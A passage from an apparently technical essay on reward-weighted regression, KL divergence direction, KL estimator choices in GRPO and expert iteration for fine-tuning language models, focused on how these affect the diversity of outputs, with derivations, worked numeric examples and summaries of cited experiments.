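Write V(π) = Σ π(y)R(y) for the average reward of a policy. Let q be any distribution that covers all the responses. Then

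log V(π) = log Σ q(y) · [π(y)R(y)/q(y)] ≥ Σ q(y) log [π(y)R(y)/q(y)]

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). The right-hand side is therefore a lower bound on the log of the average reward, and EM raises this bound in two alternating steps.

The E-step keeps the policy at π_n and chooses q to make the bound as high as possible. The two sides are equal when π_n(y)R(y)/q(y) is the same for every response, which gives

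q(y) = π_n(y)R(y)/V(π_n)

This is the current policy reweighted by reward. The M-step then keeps q fixed and changes the policy. Only the term Σ q(y) log π(y) in the bound depends on the policy, so the M-step is maximum likelihood on the reweighted samples (a forward-KL fit to q). With this q, the bound for the old policy equals its log average reward. The M-step can't lower the bound, and the new policy's log average reward is at least as high as its bound, so the average reward can't fall. This also holds for an incomplete M-step, provided it doesn't lower the bound.

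EM also connects RWR to control as inference. Since the rewards in the example lie between 0 and 1, we can treat R(y) as the probability that a judge approves y. The average reward is then the overall approval rate, and q is the posterior distribution over responses given approval. This judge differs from the earlier one only in approving with probability R instead of exp(r − 1).

The bound can be very loose for policies far from the current one. A policy that always answered B would earn the highest possible reward, but its bound is minus infinity, because q gives some probability to A, C and D. RWR with exact fits therefore can't move to a single answer in one update.

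### Convergence to an optimal policy

EM guarantees that the reward never gets worse, but not that it reaches the maximum. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that it does in an idealised setting, where the policy can represent any distribution and its values are known exactly. They first solved the M-step for problems with many states and actions:

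π_{n+1}(a|s) = π_n(a|s) · Q_n(s, a)/V_n(s)

Here Q_n(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following π_n, and V_n(s) is the average of Q_n(s, a) over actions drawn from π_n. An action becomes more likely if its Q_n(s, a) is greater than V_n(s).

Their proof of steady improvement starts with an agent that uses the new policy for one step and then returns to the old one. Its expected return is the average of Q², divided by V. This exceeds V by Var(Q)/V, which can't be negative. Using the new policy at every later step as well can't lower the return. In the four-response example, the variance of the reward is 0.039, so the first round raises the average reward by 0.039/0.855, or 0.046, from 0.855 to 0.901. Improvement stops only when all the actions the policy still takes are equally good.

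Štrupl and colleagues prove global convergence by first showing that the values converge, since they rise every round but can't exceed a fixed ceiling. Each round multiplies the ratio of a worse action's probability to a best action's by the ratio of their Q values. Once the values are close to their limits, that multiplier stays below some number less than one, so the worse action's probability shrinks geometrically. The limiting policy therefore uses only the best actions according to the limiting values. This means the limiting values satisfy Bellman's optimality equation, which only the optimal values do.

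The theorem requires strictly positive rewards and a starting policy that gives every action some probability. It also requires an exact fit, which language models don't achieve. With approximate policies, Štrupl and colleagues expect convergence to a local optimum at best.

The theorem also leaves open how the policy divides its probability among equally good actions. The proof treats all the optimal actions in a state as a single point and shows that their total probability approaches one. The division among them can be anything, and may even keep changing. How the probability is divided doesn't affect the reward, but it determines how diverse the final policy is.

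### The number of rounds as an inverse penalty

For complete responses, the division among ties can be worked out exactly. There is no future after a response, so Q is simply R(y) and stays the same in every round. Starting from π₀, repeated multiplication gives

π_n(y) = π₀(y) · R(y)ⁿ / Z_n

where Z_n makes the probabilities sum to one. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, prove this formula for image generators, assuming that each round fits its weighted data perfectly. Responses with equal rewards gain by the same factor every time, so B stays twice as likely as C.

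Updating token by token gives the same result. When only the complete response earns a reward, the Q value of each token equals the V value of the text up to and including that token. Multiplying the updates along a response therefore cancels the intermediate values, leaving R(y) divided by the average reward for the prompt.

Openings can still become more or less common relative to each other, even though equally rewarded complete answers keep their original ratio. Suppose a model starts half its proofs by induction and half by contradiction, and that 90% of the induction proofs are correct but only 10% of the contradiction proofs are. If incorrect proofs get almost no reward, induction ends up about nine times as common as contradiction, although the ratio between any two correct proofs stays the same.

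The theorem of Fan and colleagues contains no KL penalty, but one more line of algebra supplies a link. Since R(y)ⁿ equals exp(n log R(y)),

π_n(y) = π₀(y) · exp(log R(y) / (1/n)) / Z_n

This is the control-as-inference target for the reward log R with a KL coefficient of β = 1/n, so ten exact rounds have the same effect as optimising log R with β = 0.1. The table shows how the example changes, with the effective number of responses in the last two columns.

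| Rounds | A | B | C | D | Average reward | Entropy | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.855 | 3.13 | 2.74 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.901 | 2.88 | 2.68 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.00007 | 0.927 | 2.89 | 2.80 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.979 | 2.48 | 2.20 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.89 | 1.80 |

B overtakes A in the third round, and C overtakes A in the sixth. After ten rounds the shares of A, B and C are close to the 0.13, 0.58 and 0.29 of the KL-penalised target at β = 0.1, because log R is close to R − 1 when R is near 1. D does much worse under RWR because log 0.1 is −2.3, while R − 1 is only −0.9.

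A developer can also get the effect of many rounds in one by raising the weights to a power. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) describes a family of updates with weights Q^(1/α). As α goes to zero, the update approaches Q-learning, which always picks the best action. In the example, one exact round with α = 0.1 would have the same effect as ten ordinary rounds.

Only early stopping keeps the policy in RWR near its starting point. Fan and colleagues prove that if a single output has the highest reward, its probability approaches one over repeated rounds. They penalize distance from the original model to prevent this. *SIFR* (2026) reports the same problem in a related class of generative models, where repeated reweighting gradually concentrates probability near the outputs with the highest reward.

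Reaching that limit may take many rounds, however. If C had a reward of 0.99 instead of 1.0, ten rounds would lower the ratio of C to B only from 0.50 to 0.45, and lowering it to 0.01 would take about 390 rounds. With the same rewards, the KL-penalised target at β = 0.001 reduces that ratio by a factor of about 22,000. A few exact rounds of RWR should therefore preserve near-ties much better than KL-penalised training that reaches its target with a very small β.

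### Adding a constant to the rewards

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the KL-penalised target unchanged but slows RWR down. In the example, each round multiplies the ratio of A to B by 0.8. If every reward is 1 higher, the multiplier becomes 1.8/2.0, or 0.9, and the reduction that took ten rounds now takes about 21. If every reward is 10 higher, it takes about 122. The policy still approaches B and C. Štrupl and colleagues show that raising the rewards weakens their bound on the speed of convergence, and note that Dayan and Hinton had already observed the slowdown.

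The constant matters in practice because Bradley–Terry comparisons don't determine it, and some of a reward model's scores may be negative. To use such a model with RWR, a developer must shift the scores to make them positive, and the size of the shift affects how much diversity remains after a given number of rounds.

Subtracting a constant has the opposite effect. Taking 0.1 from every reward in the example gives D a weight of zero, so a single round removes it permanently. Subtracting more makes some weights negative, and training then pushes the policy away from those responses. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) analyses methods of this kind, in which the weight is the reward minus an adjustable baseline. These methods go beyond imitation, and the EM argument no longer covers them. But negative weights give a direct signal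 to make poor outputs less likely, and *SIFR* identifies the lack of this signal as a weakness of purely positive weights.

### Exponential weights

Another solution is to weight each response by exp(R/η), where η is a temperature that controls how strongly the weights favour high rewards. (It is unrelated to the sampling temperature T.) A constant added to every reward multiplies every weight by the same factor and cancels when the weights are normalised. Rewards can also be negative. After n exact rounds, the policy is

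π_n(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(nR(y)/η)

which is the control-as-inference target for the original reward with β = η/n. With η = 1, one round gives exactly the earlier target for β = 1, ten rounds give the one for β = 0.1, and a hundred give the one for β = 0.01.

Several well-known algorithms use such weights. Relative entropy policy search (REPS), which Peters, Mülling and Altun introduced in 2010, derives them by maximising expected reward under a limit on the KL divergence between the new and old distributions. That limit determines η. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) compares two later methods. Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) multiplies the old policy by exp(Q/η), whereas advantage-weighted regression (AWR) uses exp(A/η), where the advantage A is Q minus a baseline V.

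For a single prompt, V is a constant, so exact versions of the MPO and AWR updates agree if they use the same η. They can differ when one network fits many prompts. As Štrupl and colleagues note, ordinary RWR gives more weight to errors in states with a high average return. A language model trained this way would fit prompts with high average rewards more closely than others. Subtracting V largely removes this imbalance.

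How a method sets η also affects diversity. If η is fixed, the policy changes less and less as the remaining responses become similar in reward. If the method instead targets a fixed KL change each round, it must keep lowering η, which magnifies small reward differences between good responses. B and C would keep their ratio because their rewards are equal, but a response with a slightly lower reward would disappear much sooner.

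Peters and Schaal also used an adaptive exponential. For a positive cost c, their weight is τ exp(−τc), and in each round they set τ to one divided by the weighted average cost. The weights therefore become more selective as performance improves. On a simple one-dimensional problem, this made learning four times as fast. They required the transformation from cost to weight to be strictly monotonic and to have a constant integral, and believed this would preserve the optimal policy.

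Štrupl and colleagues give a counterexample. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other is a gamble that gives 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 2/3, so the first action is better. If we replace each reward r with 3ʳ, the first action has a value of 3, but the gamble has an average of (1 + 1 + 9)/3, or about 3.67. RWR on the transformed rewards would converge to the gamble. The transformation favours lucky outcomes, as conditioning on success did in the earlier gamble example.

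When a fixed reward model scores complete responses, a given response always gets the same score, so an increasing transformation can't change which response is best. It can if the reward depends on which human rater sees a response or on how a user replies. Even with noiseless scores, the transformation affects how quickly good but imperfect responses disappear.

### Stopping each fit early

RWR is closely related to policy-gradient training. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (2020) describes a gradient update as reweighting the policy to get a better distribution, then moving the policy towards it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, study a family of algorithms that take S gradient steps on each batch before drawing new samples. Setting S = 1 gives REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, while a very large S fits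 each batch almost exactly, as in RWR.

The choice of S affects how answers with equal reward fare during training. The earlier policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.30 and 0.15 and a wrong answer 0.55, and we set their rewards to 1, 1 and 0. In the softmax version of the algorithm, one gradient step of size 1 raises the ratio between the correct answers' probabilities from 2 to 2.17. If training continues on the same weighted batch, the ratio returns to 2, the ratio in the data. If the algorithm instead draws a new batch after each small step, it follows the policy gradient, which took the ratio past ten in the same example. Fitting each batch completely should therefore preserve more diversity among correct answers, at least if we ignore sampling noise.

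Wang and colleagues assume a single best action, so their theorems don't cover ties. They prove that the algorithm converges to this action for any fixed S, given a small enough learning rate. But when the best action starts out rare, the speed can depend heavily on S. With K possible actions and an initial probability x for the best one, they construct cases where REINFORCE stays near worse policies for at least on the order of x^−(K−1) steps. With S on the order of 1/x, the algorithm needs only about (1/x) log(1/x) steps. For three actions and x = 0.01, that is about 10,000 steps compared with 460, ignoring constant factors. The gap again arises because an exact fit multiplies probabilities by rewards alone, whereas a gradient step also favours actions that are already common.

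### Reward-weighted fine-tuning of a language model

In *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) applied one round of this kind of training to the open language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They present their method, Refit, as offline reinforcement learning, but its objective is the M-step of RWR, which multiplies the log-probability of each sampled conversation by its reward. A second method, Swift, first subtracts the average reward for the prompt and divides by the standard deviation, so some weights are negative.

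In each conversation, a scripted teacher posed a question, encouraged the model to think harder, and then asked for a final answer. The model attempted each task three times at different temperatures, and GPT-4o's scores for the conversations served as rewards. The comparison methods used the same conversations. STaR-GATE trained only on those with the highest rewards, while DPO trained on pairs of better and worse final answers.

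The table shows the results on six datasets when the model was told to reason before answering. The last two columns give GPT-4o's overall score, which also served as the training reward after rescaling.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | STaR-GATE | DPO | Refit | Swift | Score before | Score after Refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 6.47 | 7.12 |
| MMLU | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 5.87 | 5.59 |
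| OpenBookQA | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 5.99 | 5.84 |
| SciQA | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 7.00 | 7.64 |
| CoSQL | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 5.65 | 4.91 |
| MathDial | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 2.01 | 2.38 |

Mukherjee and colleagues also ran all six tests without the instruction to reason. Refit was more accurate than STaR-GATE in nine of the twelve experiments, which suggests that the size of the reward contains useful information that a cutoff discards. However, several of the gaps are within the margin of error, and DPO did much better than either reward-weighted method on MathDial without the reasoning instruction.

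The large gains in accuracy are harder to interpret. Refit raised accuracy in all twelve experiments, but the overall score fell in five of them, including a clear drop on CoSQL, shown in the table. On ARC, accuracy more than doubled, while GPT-4o's separate rating for choosing the correct answer rose only from 7.32 to 8.03. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving the final answer in a form that the automatic check recognises. Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure diversity, so their experiments can't test the prediction that a single round of RWR reduces diversity only slightly.

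## Mode-seeking and mass-covering: when the direction of the fit matters

RWR fits the policy by minimising forward KL, while the KL-penalised objective of RLHF is equivalent to minimising reverse KL. This difference is often used to explain why aligned models produce such similar outputs. According to this argument, a policy fitted with reverse KL is mode-seeking and concentrates on one high-probability region of the target, whereas a policy fitted with forward KL is mass-covering and spreads over all such regions. The argument comes from problems in which the policy was much simpler than its target, which is not obviously true of language models.

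### One Gaussian and two peaks

In *Variational Inference for Policy Search in changing Situations*, Neumann (2011) used a simulated cannon that had to hit a target at a given distance. At a fixed launch speed, a flat shot and a steep shot can land on the same spot, but a shot at the average of the two angles overshoots it. The policy was a Gaussian, which has only one peak, so it could not represent both solutions.

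Neumann compared two ways of fitting such a policy π to a reward-weighted distribution p. The M-projection (M for moment) minimises the forward KL, KL(p‖π), and the I-projection (I for information) minimises the reverse KL, KL(π‖p). Neumann showed that RWR is an M-projection.

A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose good actions lie near −2 and +2. The distribution p puts 60% of its probability in a peak at −2 and 40% in a peak at +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table compares three Gaussians that might approximate p.

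| Gaussian π | Mean | Standard deviation | KL(p‖π) | KL(π‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | −0.4 | 2.02 | 0.72 | 2.10 |
| Left peak only | −2 | 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.51 |
| Right peak only | +2 | 0.5 | 18.5 | 0.92 |

The broad Gaussian has the same mean and variance as p, which makes it the best forward-KL fit. It covers both peaks, but 37% of its actions fall between −1 and 1, where p has 2% of its probability. The best reverse-KL fit is the left peak. KL(π‖p) is an average over the policy's actions, so it heavily penalises actions that are very unlikely under p and barely penalises the policy for missing the right peak.

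On the cannon task, the I-projection learned faster and ended with a better policy. A robot that needs only one good shot loses little by dropping a peak, but averaging two peaks can be disastrous. Neumann warned that the I-projection can also settle on the worse peak, though it did not do so in the experiments. In the example, a local search starting near +2 would stay there. The I-projection also takes more computation because it needs gradient descent, whereas the M-projection with a Gaussian needs only a weighted mean and variance.

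A policy that can't represent two separate peaks can cover both only by also producing the answers between them, so mass-covering is not the same as diversity among good answers.

### The same target from two directions

The RLHF objective equals −β KL(π‖π\*) plus a constant, so every exact gradient step on it is also a step that reduces KL(π‖π\*). RWR can aim at the same π\* from the other side, by sampling from the reference model and weighting each response by exp(r/β). The two gradients are

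∇KL(π\*‖π) = −E_{π\*}[∇ log π(y)]

∇KL(π‖π\*) = E_π[log(π(y)/π\*(y)) · ∇ log π(y)]

The forward KL is an average over samples from the target, which nobody can draw directly. Weighting or filtering an existing model's samples approximates them, and GX-Chen and colleagues interpret STaR and RAFT, two methods that fine-tune a model on its own successful outputs, as forward-KL fits. The reverse KL is an average over the policy's own samples. Its gradient doesn't require Z, which adds the same constant to every log-ratio and so has no effect on the gradient on average. Policy-gradient training makes a reverse-KL fit largely because it can compute that fit from the samples it has.

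The two gradients also move probability at different speeds. In the four-response example at β = 0.1, with a softmax policy that starts at the reference model, the forward-KL gradient lowers D's score at a rate of 0.05, while the reverse-KL gradient lowers it at a rate of 0.38, more than seven times as fast. Tajwar and colleagues made a related argument in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024). They found that methods that sample from the current policy, or that actively lower the probability of poor responses, generally did better than maximum likelihood on fixed data, and they explained this by arguing that such "mode-seeking" objectives move probability between responses faster.

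The advantage reverses for good responses that the policy rarely produces. Suppose the target gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, but the policy now gives them 0.999 and 0.001. The gradient of the forward KL raises the rare answer's score at a rate of 0.50, and that of the reverse KL raises it at 0.007. A policy trained with reverse KL can therefore drop bad answers quickly but is slow to recover good ones that have become rare.

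### What DPO fits

DPO starts from the same target. Solving the formula for π\* for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

When this goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, the unknown β log Z cancels:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ(β log [π\*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − β log [π\*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)])

DPO replaces π\* with the trainable policy π and minimises the average of −log σ(…) over recorded pairs, where y₁ is the preferred response.

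This is maximum likelihood, so it is a forward-KL fit, but to people's choices between two responses rather than to a distribution over responses. The pairs usually come from a fixed dataset that other models or earlier versions of the policy produced. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the data connect all the responses with enough comparisons, the solution is π\*, the same as for RLHF. With less data, the two solutions can differ a lot.

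Suppose the dataset compares only A and B, and people prefer B 55% of the time. At β = 0.1 the loss is lowest when B is 4.4 times as likely as A, which is the ratio in π\*. The loss does not constrain the probabilities of C and D, so a policy that gives D a probability of 0.99 fits the data equally well if it splits the rest between A and B in the right ratio. In practice, the probabilities of responses outside the data depend on the starting point and how the network generalises. A second problem arises when each pair has only one label. If B won the only comparison with A, the loss keeps falling as the ratio of B to A grows, whatever the value of β.

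### Flexible policies

GX-Chen and colleagues repeated the two-peak comparison with two kinds of policy. When the policy was a single Gaussian, one direction of KL fit a single peak and the other fit a broad average, as usual. When the policy was a categorical distribution, which can give every outcome its own probability, both directions recovered a target with several peaks. They must do so whenever the policy can match its target exactly.

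A language model is much closer to the categorical case. Its softmax can split probability between "induction" and "contradiction" at the start of a proof without producing anything in between. The match is imperfect because one network serves every prompt, so a change for one prompt affects others. Still, the claim that RLHF collapses because it uses reverse KL needs more support than the Gaussian example. If training reached π\*, the direction of the KL would make no difference, and any lack of diversity would come from π\* itself.

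Training rarely reaches the optimum, so the direction of the KL divergence can matter. The policy starts at the reference model, which gives probability to every answer that π\* does, so it doesn't need to discover new modes. But once policy gradients have made a good answer rare, the reverse-KL gradient restores it slowly, and training can end long before the answer recovers its probability.

An answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight samples. In the other groups, policy-gradient training gets no direct information about it. A forward-KL fit to weighted samples from the same policy is no better at preserving such an answer, because maximum likelihood on eight samples lowers the probability of answers not among them. Fresh or stored samples from the reference model could keep such answers in the data, so the source of the samples may matter more than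 the direction of the KL.

### A forward-KL penalty is not a forward-KL fit

Some developers try to preserve diversity by reversing the penalty instead, so that the objective becomes

maximise E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π_ref‖π)

This forward-KL penalty grows without limit when the policy abandons a response that the reference model still produces. At the optimum, r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) must be the same number Λ for every response, which gives

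π(y) = β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y))

Λ is the one value above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. The table compares this solution with the usual target in the four-response example.

| Penalty | β | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.00001 |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.67 | 0.33 | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
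| KL(π_ref‖π) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.0006 |

As β falls, the forward-KL penalty makes worse responses rarer roughly in proportion to β, rather than exponentially. Responses with nearly the best reward also keep much more of their probability. If C's reward were 0.99 instead of 1.0, then at β = 0.001 the forward-KL penalty would make the ratio of C to B about 34 times smaller than in the reference model, compared with 22,000 times under the usual penalty. The drawback is that poor responses such as D also keep more probability. Responses with equal rewards keep their original ratio under both penalties.

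GX-Chen and colleagues argue that diversity depends more on the strength of the penalty and the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities than on the penalty's direction. Either penalty can produce a target with one peak or several, depending on β. Judging by the four-response numbers, direction still seems to matter a good deal when rewards differ and β is the same, although using the same β does not make the two penalties equally strong. In the "1 or 2" experiment, where both answers earned the same reward, neither penalty kept both answers without MARA.

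They also prove that training with a forward-KL penalty is not a forward-KL fit to any fixed target. A forward-KL fit to a distribution h changes the policy in proportion to h(y)/π(y), apart from a constant. To match the gradient of the penalised objective, h would have to be

h(y) = β π_ref(y) + (r(y) − c) π(y)

for some constant c. This contains the current policy, so the supposed target moves whenever the policy does, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward. The formula also separates the two parts of the training. The first term imitates the reference model, as supervised fine-tuning on its samples would. The second is an ordinary policy gradient, which still favours answers that are already common.

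### What the training code penalises

A program can't sum over every possible response to compute a KL divergence, so it estimates one from samples. For a response y drawn from the policy, let ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y). Three estimates of KL(π‖π_ref) are common:

k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½ (log ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

On average, k1 and k3 both give the right value, and k3 is popular because it is never negative and usually varies less. However, Tang and Munos (2025) showed in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that a good estimate of a divergence can have the wrong gradient. This happens because automatic differentiation treats the sampled response as fixed and does not account for how changing the policy changes which responses it samples.

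For k1, the gradient is ∇ log π(y), which averages to zero, so the penalty only adds noise. For k3, the gradient is (1 − ρ)∇ log π(y). The ∇ log π(y) term again averages to zero, and the −ρ∇ log π(y) term averages to the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π). A developer who puts k3 in the loss to limit KL(π‖π_ref) therefore gets a forward-KL penalty instead. k2 gives a biased estimate of the KL but the intended gradient. In small simulations, Tang and Munos confirmed that training with a differentiated k3 converges to β π_ref/(Λ − r), not to π\*.

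This affects widely used code, including implementations of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Its standard version includes k3 in the loss for each token. The explanation that RLHF collapses because it uses reverse KL is therefore inaccurate for many recent runs.

In a long response, an early token also affects which contexts the model reaches later, and so how much KL penalty it incurs there. A separate loss at each token omits this effect. With k3, such a loss compares the two models' next-token probabilities only after prefixes sampled from the current policy, so it does not correspond to a forward-KL penalty on whole responses either.

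In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the choices on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained both on competition mathematics with verifiable rewards, and either subtracted the KL estimate from the reward or put it in the loss.

| Estimate | Placement | Average effect on the gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Intended penalty, KL(π‖π_ref) | Stable |
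| k1 | Loss | None | Often unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Intended penalty plus an error term | Collapsed |
| k3 | Loss | Forward-KL penalty at each token | Stable |

At β = 0.05, models trained with k1 in the reward had higher average accuracy than models trained with k3 in the loss. For Qwen, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on university science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues did not compare the variety of answers.

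In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that putting k1 in the reward made training collapse in all three models they tried. The two results probably differ because of GRPO's normalisation, which Shah and colleagues did not use. GRPO divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation within the group. If every answer in a group is correct, only the KL terms differ, and the division inflates those differences to the size of ordinary reward differences. Yao and colleagues instead normalise the original rewards first and then subtract, for each token, β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end, which adds the missing effect on later tokens.

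With this correction, the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, had higher pass@16 on all six mathematics benchmarks than with the usual loss penalty. On AIME 2025, a hard high-school competition, it scored 45% with the correction and 22% with the usual penalty. The policy also kept a higher entropy. But for the 4-billion-parameter model, the usual penalty did better on AIME 2025, scoring 51% against 42%. A more faithful reverse-KL penalty can evidently make repeated sampling more useful, but not reliably.

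### Experiments that compare divergences

The main case for mass-covering penalties comes from *The Choice of Divergence*, by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025). Before training, they sampled eight answers to each prompt from the starting model. They put the prompts that the model almost always answered correctly into a "mastered" set, each with a stored correct answer. They then trained for reward with no penalty on the remaining prompts, and used either a forward-KL loss or a Jensen–Shannon loss on the mastered ones. The Jensen–Shannon loss compares each of two distributions with their average.

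The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries. Spider is a similar benchmark that the model did not train on. "Greedy" is the accuracy when the model always picks the most likely token, and all scores are percentages.

| Method | BIRD greedy | BIRD pass@16 | Spider greedy | Spider pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
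| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| "Reverse KL" | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

On BIRD itself, forward and reverse KL had nearly the same pass@16. Forward KL did better on Spider, and its advantage was larger on mathematics problems, where average pass@k was 60.4 before training, 61.0 after training with forward KL and 48.5 after training with reverse KL. To measure variety directly, Li and colleagues built a model that solved database problems in five styles, trained it further with each KL and drew 32 answers to each question. Most answers were in a single style after training with reverse KL, while the model trained with forward KL still used several.

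These comparisons change more than the direction of the KL. The mass-covering methods rehearse stored correct answers on mastered prompts, while the "reverse KL" baseline applies its penalty to the policy's own samples on all prompts. That baseline also follows the standard GRPO implementation, so it may have used a token-level forward-KL penalty. The experiments are therefore better evidence for rehearsal than for either direction of KL. Consistent with this, when the Jensen–Shannon method rehearsed answers to every prompt, BIRD pass@16 rose to 76.6, above the starting model's score, although greedy accuracy fell to 57.4.

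In a narrower comparison, Li and colleagues kept the stored answers fixed and varied the divergence, using a family that approaches reverse KL as its parameter α nears 0 and forward KL as α nears 1. Pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.1 to 82.5 to 83.6 as α rose from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8, and it reached 85.7 with the forward-KL loss. This is some evidence for mass-covering, but the losses' gradients differed in strength even though the losses had the same weight. At the start of training, for example, the forward-KL loss raises the probability of the stored answers, while the intermediate losses have no gradient.

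Yao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in an ablation on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They measured pass@16 for their corrected method with k3 estimates of either KL(π‖π_ref) or KL(π_ref‖π).

| Penalty | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 84.8 | 32.2 | 11.8 | 79.2 | 58.6 | 48.0 |
| Forward KL | 75.6 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 70.6 | 53.1 | 46.4 |

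Reverse KL did better on five of the six benchmarks. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL kept the entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. But when they centred the penalty by subtracting an estimated average, the order reversed on both MATH500 (68.3 for reverse KL and 75.2 for forward KL) and AIME25. The ablation also covers only one small model.

The two sets of experiments are less contradictory than they seem from their labels. Yao and colleagues estimated the forward-KL penalty from the policy's own samples, which contain little information about answers the policy has stopped giving. Li and colleagues used answers the starting model had written before training, and only stored answers like these can train a policy on something it no longer produces.

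Other researchers try to match a target distribution directly. FlowRL estimates the normalising constant Z to train the policy towards probabilities that depend on reward. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that FlowRL still minimises a reverse KL. Their method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), samples a group of responses and gives each a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where α is a temperature. It then adds a term to the GRPO loss that penalises the squared differences between these shares and the policy's. They describe this term as an approximation to forward KL that avoids very large gradients.

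The DMPO experiments used hard optimisation problems, where finding a valid solution is much easier than finding a nearly optimal one. On text problems, solution quality relative to strong conventional solvers was 43.9% for DMPO and 40.1% for GRPO. On problems with images, it was 43.1% for DMPO and 38.4% for GRPO. Higher solution quality suggests more exploration, but it is not a measure of diversity.

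*Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes GRPO's loss of diversity to reverse KL, on the grounds that without an entropy bonus the target shrinks to the single best response. But a forward-KL fit to a single-response target would collapse too. DMPO also changes the target, giving equal probability to responses with equal rewards, however rare they were in the reference model. Some of its benefit may come from that change, as with MARA, rather than from the direction of the fit.

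To avoid favouring short answers, DMPO computes its shares from the average log-probability per token, so they are not probabilities of whole responses. Two 100-token answers whose averages differ by 0.1 get shares of 0.52 and 0.48, although the policy is about 22,000 times as likely to produce one as the other. A small matching loss therefore does not guarantee that the policy samples both answers equally often. Each group also contains only responses that the policy has just produced, so DMPO can't recover an answer that the policy no longer samples.

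## Expert iteration: repetition, sampling noise and the loss of alternative solutions

RWR weights each sample by its reward. Expert iteration uses only two weights, 1 for results worth imitating and 0 for the rest. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced the method with a program that learned the board game Hex. A neural network proposed moves quickly, and a tree search guided by the network looked ahead to find better ones. The network then learned to imitate the search, which made the next search stronger. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go through a similar loop.

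Language-model versions mostly replace the tree search with repeated sampling and a filter. STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) fine-tunes a model on the reasoning that led it to correct answers, then samples again from the improved model. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (Yuan et al., 2023) draws many solutions to each problem and keeps the correct ones. RAFT (Dong et al., 2023) scores samples with a reward model and keeps the best. ReST-EM (Singh et al., 2023) keeps correct samples and takes its name from the EM argument behind RWR. According to *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026), rejection-sampling fine-tuning is now common, including as a warm-up before reinforcement learning.

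### Exact rounds

Let ρ be the pass rate, the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. With weights of 0 and 1, an exact round of RWR turns the policy π into

π⁺(y) = π(y)/ρ if y is correct, and 0 otherwise

This is the model conditioned on success. A second round changes nothing, because every remaining response has a weight of 1. In the four-response example, a filter that accepts rewards of at least 0.9 gives B a probability of 0.67 and C 0.33 after one round. Ordinary RWR converges to the same probabilities over many rounds.

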